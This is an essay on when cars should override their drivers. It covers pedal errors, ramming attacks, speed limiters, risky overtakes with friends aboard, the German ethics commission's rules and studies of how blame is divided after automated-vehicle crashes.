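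A driver trapped on a railway crossing may have to push through the lowered barrier, and a car that blocks the accelerator would leave them on the track. One solution is to let the driver override the car by releasing the accelerator and pressing it again. A driver who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake tends to keep pressing, so releasing and pressing again is better evidence of intent than pressing harder.

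Asking the driver afterwards may not reveal what they did either. In 2019 an 87-year-old driver in Tokyo's Ikebukuro district killed a woman and her three-year-old daughter. He maintained that his car had malfunctioned, but in 2021 a court found that he had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. The UN test would not have covered his crash, because he was already driving along a road rather than starting from rest beside an obstacle.

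When a driver presses the accelerator by mistake while trying to brake, cutting the power does what the driver intended. On Hooker and Kim's account of autonomy, nothing morally important is lost. Pedal error therefore belongs in the same moral category as inattention, even though the car's sensors register a hard press on the accelerator. The only serious dispute is over the system's reliability.

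### When the driver means to hit people

In December 2016 a man killed a lorry driver in Berlin and drove his lorry into a crowded Christmas market, where 11 people died. German media reported that the lorry stopped after 70 to 80 metres because its automatic brakes came on. If so, the system probably saved lives, although nobody can know how far the attacker would otherwise have driven.

AEB cannot be relied on to stop an attack. The European rules at the time included no test with pedestrians, so a lorry could comply without being able to recognise a crowd. Drivers could also interrupt the braking, so an attacker who knew this could have floored the accelerator and carried on.

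A manufacturer could stop drivers from overriding the brakes by accelerating whenever the system detects a person ahead. Nobody would defend an attacker's claim to autonomy, but attacks are so rare that almost everyone who accelerates against the brakes has some other reason. Most will be startled drivers or people whose car has braked for a shadow. A few may be escaping from an armed person standing in front of the car. Removing the override would prevent drivers from cancelling a false activation, in order to stop a kind of attack that most cars will never be involved in.

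With geofencing, a vehicle compares its satellite position with a boundary on a digital map and limits its speed inside that boundary, without having to recognise people. After an attacker killed five people with a stolen lorry in Stockholm in April 2017, the Swedish government commissioned tests of the idea with cities and vehicle manufacturers. In Gothenburg, Volvo's electric buses have slowed down automatically in selected zones.

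These buses show that a digital boundary can work on a vehicle in ordinary service. However, their drivers and operators wanted the system to work, so the buses are poor evidence of whether it would stop someone who wants to defeat it. An attacker could choose an older lorry without the technology or block the satellite signal with a jammer. If the limit did hold, people would have more time to get out of the way. A lorry takes 4.8 seconds to cover 80 metres at 60 km/h and 9.6 seconds at 30 km/h.

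Almost everyone agrees that a car should stop a driver who is using it to attack people. People can reasonably disagree about whether the technology would stop such a driver, and about how much inconvenience and risk ordinary drivers should accept to have it.

### Does the risk to others justify a limiter in every car?

John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that society may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Under this principle, protecting the driver does not justify a limiter, but protecting a child in the road may.

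Some philosophers conclude that every car should have a speed limiter that its driver cannot override. Speeding is common and exposes pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers to a risk they have not accepted. The law already forbids it, so a limiter takes away no legal option. Fines and cameras have not stopped it. Estimates based on trials suggest that such limiters would prevent between a quarter and a half of fatal crashes. Because these estimates are old and their range is wide, they are better evidence that the benefit would be large than of its exact size.

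The weakest step is the move from harm to risk. Someone driving at 130 km/h on an empty motorway with a limit of 120 will almost certainly hurt nobody. Mill's principle permits society to prevent harm, but it does not specify how small a risk is too small to count. A defender of limiters can answer that drivers are bad judges of which roads are empty, and that a rule has to cover every driver. How often drivers misjudge this is a question of fact, but people who agree on every crash statistic can still disagree about how much risk a person may impose to arrive sooner, because that is a question of values.

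#### Emergencies

The usual counterexample is a parent rushing a sick child to hospital. Over 10 kilometres, driving at a steady 70 km/h instead of 50 saves 3.4 minutes, and junctions would reduce the saving. The time saved would rarely change the outcome, but it might for a child who cannot breathe.

Washington State's allowance of three cancellations a month deals with most of this objection. The driver decides when to cancel, so the car does not have to recognise the emergency, which was the difficulty in the Andersons' hospital case. Some drivers will use the allowance to get to work on time, but they would still speed far less than before. The remaining disagreement is about values, since the parent saves time by putting other people's children at greater risk.

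A speed limiter could make overtaking more dangerous by prolonging it. A car that has to gain 50 metres on a lorry travelling at 80 km/h needs 18 seconds and 450 metres at 90 km/h, but only 6 seconds and about 180 metres at 110 km/h. The limiter could trap a driver beside the lorry with a vehicle approaching, but it could also protect drivers who know about it and therefore stay behind the lorry. Researchers can find out which happens more often by observing drivers.

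#### Wrong speed limits

The European rules require a system to have the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the total distance driven in a test, and for at least 80% of the distance on each type of road. The signs in the test must be undamaged and clearly visible. Even with signs in that condition, someone who drives 12,000 kilometres a year could cover 1,200 of them with a wrong limit or none. The system also doesn't have to account for limits that depend on the weather or the time of day.

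An error of this kind causes only a needless beep if the system just warns the driver, but it could be dangerous if the car has a limiter that the driver cannot cancel. If a car doing 130 km/h on a motorway took its limit from a 50 km/h road alongside and slowed at 3 m/s², it would be down to 50 km/h in 7.4 seconds, with other traffic still approaching at 130 km/h. A hard intervention may therefore need a much more accurate map than a soft one.

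Better maps and cameras would reduce this problem, but until they do, it is the strongest reason to let drivers cancel an intervention. Public acceptance is another reason. Edinburgh Napier University's *Adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance in UK Vehicles* (2024) reports that most of the people it studied, who had a professional interest in the subject in the UK, wanted public support before the technology became standard. Even among those who favoured systems that intervene, half thought advisory ones could come first to build trust.

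#### Surveillance

A speed limiter needs the car's location but does not have to share it. The European rules prohibit the system from storing or transmitting data on individual speeding incidents, except where its operation or other vehicle approval rules require it. Manufacturers have to report only overall figures, such as the share of distance driven with the system off.

Speed limiters for offenders are different because the authorities want proof of compliance. Virginia requires an electronic log that can reach the state commission within 24 hours. New York's statute also allows monitoring, but restricts the data to that purpose, bars their use in other court cases and requires the city to destroy them when the driver's term ends. Families for Safe Streets calls limiters a "non-surveillance approach", a description that fits the European rules much better than Virginia's log.

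Privacy can also conflict with letting drivers cancel the limiter in an emergency. If cancellations aren't recorded, nobody can check whether there was an emergency. A car can enforce a quota of three cancellations without reporting them, but if drivers may cancel only for good reason, somebody has to examine the reason. Engineers can establish what data a system collects, but whether a convicted driver should have to give up that much privacy is a political choice.

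#### The worth of choosing to obey

Some critics object to a limiter even if it is accurate, private and easy to cancel in an emergency. A driver who slows down outside a school because children might run out is acting well. If the car cannot go faster, the driver cannot make that choice, and may get out of the habit of thinking about it.

Drivers seem to lose little moral choice when a car prevents speeding, since they still choose how closely to follow a cyclist, whether to look at a phone and whether to give way. Bollards at the entrance to a pedestrian street also stop drivers from breaking the law, and few people think this damages drivers' characters. Above all, letting drivers speed so that they can exercise moral choice would put other people at risk. Still, no trial could refute somebody who thinks freely chosen obedience is worth some extra danger, because the disagreement is about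 what to weigh against the danger.

### Would safer automated cars make human driving indefensible?

Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, take the argument from risk much further. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to endanger others who have not consented. Society tolerates the danger of ordinary driving because people need to travel. Once a fully automated car can make the same journey more safely for others, a person who chooses to drive exposes them to unnecessary risk. Sparrow and Howard compare such a driver to a drunk robot and conclude that manual driving should then be illegal.

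Their comparison is with a car that can drive the whole journey without supervision. A car that can brake in an emergency but still needs a driver does not meet that condition, so the argument does not directly support overruling drivers in today's cars.

An automated car that is safer than the average driver may still be more dangerous than most drivers. Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that a small group of young or reckless drivers causes most deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of drivers cause half of all deaths, and that everyone drives the same distance. If the average driver's risk is 1, each reckless driver's is 10 and everyone else's is about 0.53. An automated car with a risk of 0.8 is then safer than the average driver but more dangerous than 95% of drivers. Requiring everyone to use it would reduce total deaths, even though it would drive more dangerously than most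 of the people it replaced.

Someone who cares only about the total would accept this, but someone who thinks each person deserves separate consideration might let the careful 95% keep driving and restrict the rest, which is roughly what the American limiter laws do. Sparrow and Howard predict that the dilemma would not last, because engineers who can build a car that drives better than the average driver will soon build one that drives better than the best, though they do not claim to know when.

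They also acknowledge that concern about road deaths has not led the public to demand speed limiters, which is awkward for their view. They explain this by saying that a limiter looks like a restriction on what the car can do, whereas a self-driving car frees its owner from a chore. If they are right, people may resist a device that lowers their speed by 10 km/h but welcome one that takes over all the driving.

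## Should a car stop a manoeuvre that endangers the driver's friends?

A driver with three friends in the car pulls out to pass a lorry on a country road, just before a bend, and one of the friends shouts to go back. The lorry is doing 70 km/h and the car 90. To pass, the car must gain 45 metres on the lorry, which takes about 8 seconds. The car covers about 200 metres in that time, and so would an oncoming car at the same speed. The driver therefore needs about 400 metres of empty road but can see only 150.

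Like a speeding driver, this driver is awake and acting on purpose, but is mainly endangering friends and presumably doesn't want to hurt them. Whether the car should step in depends on details missing from the question.

### Four ways to endanger a friend

| Situation | What the driver is doing | Have the friends agreed? | Who else is in danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind overtake | passing a lorry before a bend | no, at least one objects | people in oncoming vehicles |
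| Agreed risk | taking a mountain road fast, for fun | yes | anyone else on the road |
| Swerve for a stranger | steering towards a tree to miss a pedestrian | there was no time to ask | the pedestrian, if the driver doesn't swerve |
| Prank | driving at friends in a car park, meaning to stop just short | perhaps | hardly anyone |

The friendship makes little difference in the blind overtake, because passengers in a taxi could object to it just as strongly. On the mountain road, the friends' agreement is what matters, but they can't agree on behalf of a cyclist round the next bend.

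The easiest case to judge is the prank in which a driver heads towards friends and plans to stop just short of them. The car can detect pedestrians but cannot tell that they are friends. If the driver is doing 30 km/h and plans to stop a metre short by braking at 8 m/s², braking a fifth of a second late means hitting them at about 12 km/h. Automatic braking would prevent a collision that nobody there wants, although a driver who floors the accelerator for effect might override the braking.

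Only in the swerve does protecting the friends mean harming somebody else.

### What people think about sacrificing friends

No published study appears to have tested whether people think a car should stop a driver who is endangering friends. The closest evidence comes from experiments about sacrificing one person to save several.

Hao, Liu and Li (2015), in *Latent Fairness in Adults’ Relationship-Based Moral Judgments*, told 65 students that a large ball was rolling towards five strangers and would badly hurt them. The students could divert it onto a track where it would hurt one person instead. About half said they should divert it if that person was a stranger. The published comparisons imply that only about one in eight would have diverted it towards a best friend.

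Almost all the students (97%) gave the same answer for a best friend as for a relative. Studies that put a relative in the car may therefore be a fair guide to what people think about friends.

In the first experiment in Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for an automated car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In a later experiment, 259 people imagined somebody else in the car with them. The companion was a colleague or a family member, and there were 10 or 20 pedestrians in the road, according to Li, Zhang and colleagues, who reused the data in *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* (2022). Participants still approved of the sacrifice when the companion was a relative. But as Li and colleagues note, most people would rather buy a car that puts its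 occupants first.

These results differ from those of the ball experiment, perhaps because the students there had to harm a friend who was otherwise safe, whereas in the car the participant would die too and a computer would steer.

People's judgements also depend on whose place they imagine themselves in. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes an experiment by Frank and colleagues in which people who imagined being the passenger were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, although most of them still preferred to sacrifice the passenger.

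None of this is very relevant to the blind overtake, where the driver is not trying to save anyone. The experiments are more relevant to the swerve, but in them the car makes the choice and has no driver to overrule.

### The case for stopping the driver

Someone who gets into a friend's car accepts the ordinary risks of driving, which do not include passing a lorry before a blind bend. Even if the driver asks before taking such a risk, every passenger has to agree. If, for example, each of three friends is 80% likely to accept and they decide independently, all three will accept only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Silence is poor evidence of consent. One passenger may be asleep, and another who laughed at the first fast bend may be frightened by the third but not want to look timid.

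Passengers also have no good way to protect themselves. They can shout, but they have no brake pedal and cannot get out, and grabbing the steering wheel could cause a crash. They may not know the car's safety settings, which the driver can usually change before setting off.

Friendship does not give the driver permission to take the risk either. Many people think we owe friends more care than we owe strangers. If so, this driver has a stronger reason than a taxi driver to stay behind the lorry. The people coming the other way have no part in the friendship, and even Mill's harm principle allows society to protect them.

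### The case for leaving the decision to the driver

The driver may have information that the car lacks. For example, the driver may have looked across a field on the approach to the bend and seen that the road beyond was empty. The car's sensors may have missed this, or its software may not have used this information when assessing the overtake a few seconds later.

The driver will also have to answer for a crash, in court and to the friends' families. It seems unfair to hold someone responsible for a decision that a machine has taken away from them. This argument against intervening is stronger when an experienced driver has judged the gap carefully than when a driver is showing off, and a passenger who is hurt will find no comfort in it.

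A driver's special concern for a friend can be a reason for the car to defer to the driver when the driver has to choose whom to protect. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the driver brakes but stays in the lane, because swerving would send the car into a tree with a friend in the front seat. Many people would think the friendship justified this choice, or at least excused it. The manufacturer has no such relationship, and a car that forced the swerve would impose a sacrifice that the driver had a personal reason to refuse.

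If the driver swerves towards a tree to avoid a stranger, the driver's special concern for the friends in the car counts against the manoeuvre. But a car that stopped the swerve would hit the stranger to protect those friends, and it is hard to see why the manufacturer should make that choice.

A driver makes one decision in a particular situation, while a manufacturer would decide in advance for thousands of strangers. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen points out that programming lets designers apply principles for distributing risk beforehand, rather than only using them to judge decisions afterwards. Some people see that as an advantage, because designers have time to think. In *Self-Driving Vehicles, Autonomy and Justice*, Bracanović disputes the common view that cars should have mandatory settings that treat passengers and pedestrians impartially,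 partly because such settings conflict with autonomy.

### What the German ethics commission decided

The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had fourteen members, including lawyers, philosophers, engineers and a bishop. Several of its twenty rules concern crashes that a car cannot avoid:

- The car must put human life before animals and property.
- Engineers cannot program a choice between one life and another in a way that is "ethically unquestionable", because it depends on the actual situation.
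- The car must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another, and people involved in creating the risk must not sacrifice those who are not.

The rule seems meant to prevent a car from choosing whom to protect based on who they are. Protecting someone because they are the driver's friend would be such a choice, even though friendship is a relationship with the driver and is not among the personal features listed.

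The commission gives an example similar to the swerve. A car is travelling along a hillside with children in the road ahead, and a human driver could either go over the cliff or risk killing them. The commission objects to a programmer making this decision, even correctly, because people would then no longer make life-and-death decisions for themselves. It also rejects any obligation to sacrifice oneself for others.

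The example mentions no passengers. If three friends are in the car, a driver who goes over the cliff takes them too, so respecting the driver's self-determination means letting one person decide for four. The commission's argument shows why a manufacturer should not make the choice, but not that the driver has a right to make it for the friends.

The commission allows programming that reduces the number of people hurt, provided it lowers the risk to every road user equally. It compares this with compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will suffer a side effect. But its members could not agree what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and the car can save only some of them.

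The commission says that autonomy includes the freedom to make unreasonable decisions, such as driving more aggressively, and that no ethical rule always puts safety before freedom. It welcomes systems that warn a tired driver but is much more critical of commands that the driver has to obey. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, also thinks that nobody should have to give up control of their car, according to TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*.

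These passages support letting the friends continue their fast drive on the mountain road if it is otherwise empty. They offer less support for allowing the blind overtake, because the commission also wants personal freedom balanced against the freedom and safety of others. The commission was mainly considering cars that do all the driving, at least on some roads, so its rules apply to an emergency override only by analogy.

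The public may not share all its views. In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) found that people facing driving dilemmas took the victims' ages into account, would swerve onto a pavement to save more lives, and were surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves. But people who would sacrifice themselves may not be willing to sacrifice their friends.

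### A duty of care instead of a ranking

Gerdes rejects the idea that a car should decide whose life is worth more. In the Stanford HAI interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he proposes that an automated car should instead observe the duty of care that drivers already owe each other. If a cyclist rides in front of the car, he says, it should do everything physically possible to avoid the cyclist "without dragging anybody else into it".

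*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, including Gerdes, 2022) turns this into rules. The car may not resolve a conflict with one road user by breaching its duty to another. It may break a traffic rule if necessary to avoid an imminent collision or make it less harmful, but only if it breaches no duty to anyone else. For example, it may cross a solid line to avoid hitting a cyclist if the other lane is clear.

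The paper's rules are for automated cars, but they are based on what American law expects of human drivers, so they are fairly easy to apply to the four situations. The model traffic code quoted in the paper forbids drivers to leave their lane until they have made sure that it is safe. The paper adds that moving into an area the car cannot see may count as negligence, even in an emergency. Stopping the blind overtake before it begins would therefore protect the oncoming driver without requiring anyone to weigh that driver's life against a passenger's.

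The swerve is harder to judge. If the car may not endanger anyone else to avoid the pedestrian, it should brake as hard as it can and steer only where there is room. Gerdes says the car has obligations to its passengers too, which suggests that it should not steer into the tree. But both points are about what an automated car should do, and they don't show that a car should undo a swerve its driver has already chosen.

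D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, however slight, which avoids having to predict injuries. This has an odd result when the injuries are unequal. If a car could save a child only by scraping the side of a vehicle in the next lane at low speed, the rule would apparently forbid the manoeuvre. Most people would want the driver to do it, and few would want the car to prevent it.

### Cars that favour their occupants

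Most people care more about their friends and family than about strangers on the road, and will prefer a car that puts their friends and family first. Todd Karhu, then a research fellow at Stanford, discussed such cars in a talk based on joint work with Tomi Francis. Stanford HAI's announcement of the talk, *HAI Weekly Seminar with Todd Karhu* (2019), defines an "occupant-favoring" car as one that tends to reduce harm to its passengers even when this causes greater harm to people in other vehicles. Karhu considered reasons for and against banning these cars, including the possibility that every passenger would be safer if nobody could use one.

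An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a passenger's risk of death is 10 in a million when no cars favour their occupants. If the passenger's own car favours its occupants, it lowers that risk by 1 in a million, but if all the other cars do the same, they raise it by 3 in a million.

| | Other cars are impartial | Other cars favour their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Your car is impartial | 10 | 13 |
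| Your car favours you | 9 | 12 |

You are safer in a car that favours you, whatever the others do. But if everyone chooses such a car, everyone's risk is 12 instead of 10.

The same could be true of drivers who favour their friends. Your friends are strangers to most other drivers, so they might be safer if nobody accepted greater harm to strangers to spare their own passengers. Concern for friends could therefore be a reason to support an impartial rule. This argument is about how to program cars, though, and it would be harsh to blame a driver who instinctively protected a friend.

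### When the answer depends on the car's confidence

Return to the blind overtake, but suppose the car is already beside the lorry when its radar picks up a faint signal from the bend. It may be an oncoming vehicle or a reflection from a road sign. The car can leave the driver alone, or brake and steer back behind the lorry, which is itself dangerous. All the numbers here are invented:

- If a vehicle is coming and the car leaves the driver alone, an average of 1 person dies.
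- If a vehicle is coming and the car intervenes, an average of 0.2 die.
- If nothing is coming and the car leaves the driver alone, nobody dies.
- If nothing is coming and the car intervenes, an average of 0.1 die, because it may hit the lorry or a vehicle behind.

Let *p* be the car's confidence that a vehicle is coming. The expected number of deaths is *p* if the car does not intervene and 0.2*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) if it does.

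| Confidence that a vehicle is coming | Leave the driver alone | Intervene | Fewer deaths expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.105 | leave alone |
| 11% | 0.11 | 0.11 | about equal |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.13 | intervene |

The verdict reverses at about 11%, even though nobody's values have changed. That threshold depends on how dangerous it is to return behind the lorry.

The driver's decision to overtake is also evidence that the road is clear. Suppose the car puts the chance of an oncoming vehicle at 30% before taking that decision into account, and drivers are one-tenth as likely to pull out here when a vehicle is coming as when the road is clear, because some of them can see across the field. The odds of an oncoming vehicle then fall from 30:70 to 3:70, or about 4%, and the car should not intervene. If the driver is reckless and equally likely to pull out either way, the decision is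 not evidence about the road, so the car should keep its estimate at 30% and intervene.

This calculation works because mostly the same people are in danger whatever the car does. In the swerve, the friend is in danger if the driver continues, and the pedestrian is in danger if the driver does not. Even if the car could predict with certainty that the person in danger would die in each case, whether it should stop the driver would still be an open question.

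### Is leaving the driver alone neutral?

Hooker and Kim argued against the Andersons that not choosing is also a choice, and this applies to a manufacturer that always defers to the driver to stay out of such disputes. Gerdes similarly points out that cars from companies that say they do not program for dilemmas will still "behave in some way" when one occurs.

Suppose an engineer writes code that would stop blind overtakes, tests it successfully, and deletes it before the car goes on sale. If a passenger then dies in such an overtake, the engineer can hardly avoid responsibility by saying that the car did nothing. Responsibility is less clear if nobody ever wrote the code, but a company that could easily have written it and decided not to also made a decision that affected the passenger's safety.

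The law often treats failing to help more leniently than causing harm. In *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, Goodall (2014) explains that under American common law a bystander usually has no duty to rescue a stranger. Exceptions include people who caused the danger, are contracted to help, or have a special relationship with the victim, such as that of parent and child. Goodall notes that these rules apply to people, not products, and that many countries in Europe and Latin America penalise failing to help.

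In a blind overtake, the car's engine is pushing the driver's friends towards the bend, so the car is not much like a bystander. The driver chose the manoeuvre, however, and is therefore more responsible than the manufacturer. That may justify leaving the driver in control, although doing so is still not neutral.

Goodall also mentions that someone who begins a rescue takes on a duty to continue it, because others may have held back from helping. This makes sense for cars too, because a car that starts to pull back behind the lorry but doesn't finish could leave the driver worse off, still in the oncoming lane but at a lower speed.

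Many people seem to find inaction more acceptable. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 102 people how to program a car that would kill one of two people. Participants could choose whom to save or pick an impartial rule that ignored personal features. They picked the impartial rule 76% of the time when the rule was inaction, 67% when it was a random choice and 61% when it was to alternate between victims. But when the two people differed in age, participants picked an impartial rule only 41% of the time.

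The result does not easily apply to a car with a human driver. For an automated car, inaction means staying on course, so the victim is whoever happens to be in the way. If a car leaves its driver in control, the victim depends on what the driver wants, including any preference for friends, so deferring to the driver is not impartial.

### Is there anything between obeying and overriding?

A warning leaves the decision to the driver and may be enough if the driver has misjudged the distance. In the blind overtake, it would also alert the passengers to the danger, which might encourage a timid one to speak up. The warning has to come before the driver pulls out, because it is of little use once the car is beside the lorry.

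Slowing down helps on the mountain road, and braking in a straight line helps in the car park. In the blind overtake, slowing down helps only while the car is still behind the lorry. Once the car is alongside, slowing down would prolong the overtake, as a speed limiter can.

Passengers could have a way to object, such as a button. Some Japanese coaches already have one for passengers to press if the driver falls ill. But a nervous passenger could press it during a safe overtake, and a drunk one could press it for fun, so it should not operate the brakes directly. It could instead make the car quicker to intervene. Euro NCAP already rewards a similar adjustment, in which cars brake earlier for impaired drivers.

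In the radar example, the careful driver's decision had reduced the car's confidence that a vehicle was coming to 4%. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that passengers are five times as likely to press the button when a vehicle is coming as when the road is clear. One press then raises the car's confidence to about 18%, which is high enough to justify intervening again. If passengers press the button just as often when the road is clear, a press is not evidence of an oncoming vehicle and the car's confidence should not change. The press still shows that someone has not consented, which is a reason to stop the overtake before it begins.

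The most cautious option is to intervene only when every reasonable way of judging the case favours it. This is close to Anderson and Anderson's view that machines should not decide where ethicists disagree. With three ways of judging, the results might be:

| Situation | Fewest deaths | Duty of care | Consent | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind overtake, not yet begun | stop it | stop it | stop it | intervenes |
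| Blind overtake, already beside the lorry | depends on confidence | depends on confidence | stop it | intervenes only if confident |
| Fast drive on an empty mountain road, friends agree | slow down | no breach | leave alone | warns |
| Swerve towards a tree to miss a pedestrian | depends on who would die | disputed | nobody has consented | leaves the driver alone |
| Prank in a car park | brake | brake | brake | intervenes |

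The friends on the mountain road may have agreed to a fast drive, and the friends in the car park may have agreed to be frightened, but presumably none of them agreed to be hit or killed. Braking only at the last moment before a crash is therefore consistent with what they wanted.

This rule would let some people die who would be saved by a rule that allowed the car to intervene more often. Someone also still has to decide which ways of judging are reasonable. If they included the view that a driver's deliberate choice must always prevail, the car could not stop even the blind overtake. If they accepted only the number of deaths as a measure, the car would slow the friends on an empty road against the wishes of everyone in the car.

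## Who is blamed when the car intervenes, or fails to?

If a car lets its driver begin a blind overtake and a passenger dies, most people will probably blame the driver, even though leaving the driver in control was also a choice. If the car brakes for a shadow and causes a pile-up, people will blame the manufacturer, because the driver has done nothing wrong. A manufacturer that expects this has a reason to build cars that intervene less, even where intervening would save more lives.

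### Hank and the car that can overrule him

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested how people divide the blame when a human and a machine share control. In one of the study's stories, Hank is driving on a two-lane mountain road. He rounds a bend, sees a man walking in his lane and brakes, but the brakes fail. The other lane is empty, but Hank doesn't swerve, and neither does the car's software, which can override him. The car kills the man. The researchers call this a missed intervention.

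The other story describes a bad intervention. The pedestrian is in the other lane and Hank's lane is clear, so he rightly keeps going straight, but the software overrides him and steers into the pedestrian.

Some participants read versions in which the software was driving and Hank could overrule it. Others read about cars with two human drivers, two programs, or a single driver of either kind. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, both on 100-point scales. The figures below combine the two ratings. In the second experiment, some participants rated the manufacturer instead of the car.

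| Who drives | Error | Car, 1st experiment | Hank, 1st experiment | Car or maker, 2nd experiment | Hank, 2nd experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hank; the car can overrule him | bad intervention by the car | 84 | 19 | 78 | 24 |
| Hank; the car can overrule him | missed intervention | 53 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| The car; Hank can overrule it | bad intervention by Hank | 16 | 87 | 22 | 83 |
| The car; Hank can overrule it | missed intervention | 57 | 73 | 60 | 70 |

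When only the driver or only the car made a mistake, participants put most of the blame on the one that made it. When both failed to act, they blamed the driver more than the car. A car that could overrule the driver received about 30 points less blame for failing to save a pedestrian than for steering into one.

The car seems to have received less blame because it shared the driving with a human, Hank. When two programs shared the driving and both failed to act, each received about 68 points of blame, compared with about 74 for each of two humans. Participants rated Hank and the software as about equally competent, so low expectations of the software don't explain why the car was blamed less than Hank. One possible explanation is that people are unsure whether a machine can deserve blame.

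### How big is the difference?

Awad and Levine (2020) published the work with two more experiments, which described the missed intervention in a realistic newspaper article. The table shows how much more blame Hank received than the car or its manufacturer when both he and the car failed to act.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Extra blame on Hank |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Original stories | 786 | 16.9 points |
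| 2. Original stories | 382 | 17.5 points |
| 3. Either one or five pedestrians must die | 389 | 3.6 points |
| 4. Newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 points |
| 5. Newspaper article, representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

The gap runs in the same direction in every experiment, but its size varies. The first four experiments recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The fifth used the same design as the fourth with a sample chosen to match the American population, and the gap shrank from 10.7 points to 2.6. The published regression implies ratings of about 67 for the car and 69 for Hank. With 2,000 participants, even a difference this small is statistically reliable, but it is unlikely to decide a court case.

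The third result also depends on the analysis. The 2018 version reported no effect, while the published version excluded the ratings of the car's programmer and found a small effect.

Neither newspaper experiment included a bad intervention, so the 30-point drop in the car's blame was measured only among online workers. Nobody has shown that it would be as large in the general population.

### What the stories leave out

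Hank sees the pedestrian and the empty lane and still does nothing, but the drivers AEB helps have usually not seen the danger, so people might judge them more kindly. The failed brakes also complicate the results, since some participants may have blamed the manufacturer for those as well as for the software.

The bad intervention is also an unusual one, a swerve into another lane, which the UN's 2018 rules on emergency steering prohibit on marked roads. If a car instead brakes for no reason and is hit from behind, people might partly blame a driver who was following too closely.

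None of the stories describes a driver cancelling a correct intervention. This gap matters because most of today's interventions are soft, meaning the driver can override them.

Awad and Levine acknowledge that participants knew the crashes were hypothetical, and that press coverage and community leaders also shape the public's reaction to a real crash. Unlike survey participants, jurors also hear evidence from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and have to discuss the case with each other.

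### What later studies found

One later study seems to contradict these results. Researchers led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University found that people blame a car's automation and manufacturer more than the human driver (Society for Risk Analysis, *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, 2021).

The two findings may be compatible, because the studies may have asked different questions. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes research in which people judged a crash caused by automation more harshly than an equally serious one caused by a human. Awad and colleagues' main result concerns a single crash in which both the human and the automation made a mistake. A person could find a machine's error more shocking and still think that a driver who was there should have prevented it. *The Double Standard of Ownership*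 notes that people sometimes blame the human more when the human oversees the car or shares control of it.

How people assign responsibility also depends on whether the machine did anything. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, people judged a driver who had an AI assistant. After a crash, they rated the assistant 143 points less responsible than the driver if it had been inactive, but only 68 points less if it had been active. When there was no crash, they held the driver and the active assistant about equally responsible for the outcome. A manufacturer whose system acts may therefore get more of both the credit and the blame.

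People can also hold a person who isn't driving responsible. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) asked 34 staff at a Japanese fire station about ambulances whose crews would not have to touch the wheel or pedals. Twenty-one said the crew would be most responsible for a crash on an ordinary journey, and eight said the automated system or its manufacturer would be. For a crash on an emergency journey, the numbers were 19 and nine.

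The sample is tiny, and the respondents were judging people in their own job, so their answers may reflect professional duty more than a view about fault. But the result resembles what Madeleine Elish, a researcher whose work the paper discusses, calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a system they had little control over.

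### How the law divides responsibility

A court can hold the driver liable for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care, and the manufacturer liable for a defective product. It can often divide liability for the same crash between them. Rules vary between countries and between American states, but the arguments are usually similar.

| What happened | Case against the driver | Case against the manufacturer |
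|---|---|---|
| The car brakes or swerves for no reason | weak, unless the driver had time to correct it | strong, because the car caused the danger |
| The car fails to act | strong, if a careful driver would have acted | depends on whether the system should have coped |
| The driver cancels a justified intervention | strong, unless a careful driver might have done the same | depends on whether the design made it too easy to cancel by accident |

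A missed activation is harder to prove as a defect because no system can prevent every crash. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, hit a lorry turning across its path, killing the driver. Neither he nor the car had braked. NHTSA investigated and found no defect, partly because automatic brakes at the time were designed to respond to vehicles ahead, not vehicles crossing the road. Tesla maintained that the human remains responsible in assisted driving, according to PropertyCasualty360's *The road ahead for semi-autonomous vehicle crash liability* (2021).

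That argument was less successful in a later case. In 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, reached for a dropped phone while his Tesla was on Autopilot. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that this had overridden the car's speed control and made him solely responsible. In August 2025 a federal jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

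The jury blamed the driver more, as Awad and colleagues' participants did. In their first experiment, when the car was driving and both it and Hank failed to act, the car received 57 points and Hank 73, which made the car's share 44% of the total. But participants could give both a high score, whereas a jury's shares must add up to 100%. The size of the award also shows that a manufacturer can receive the smaller share of the blame and still owe a very large sum.

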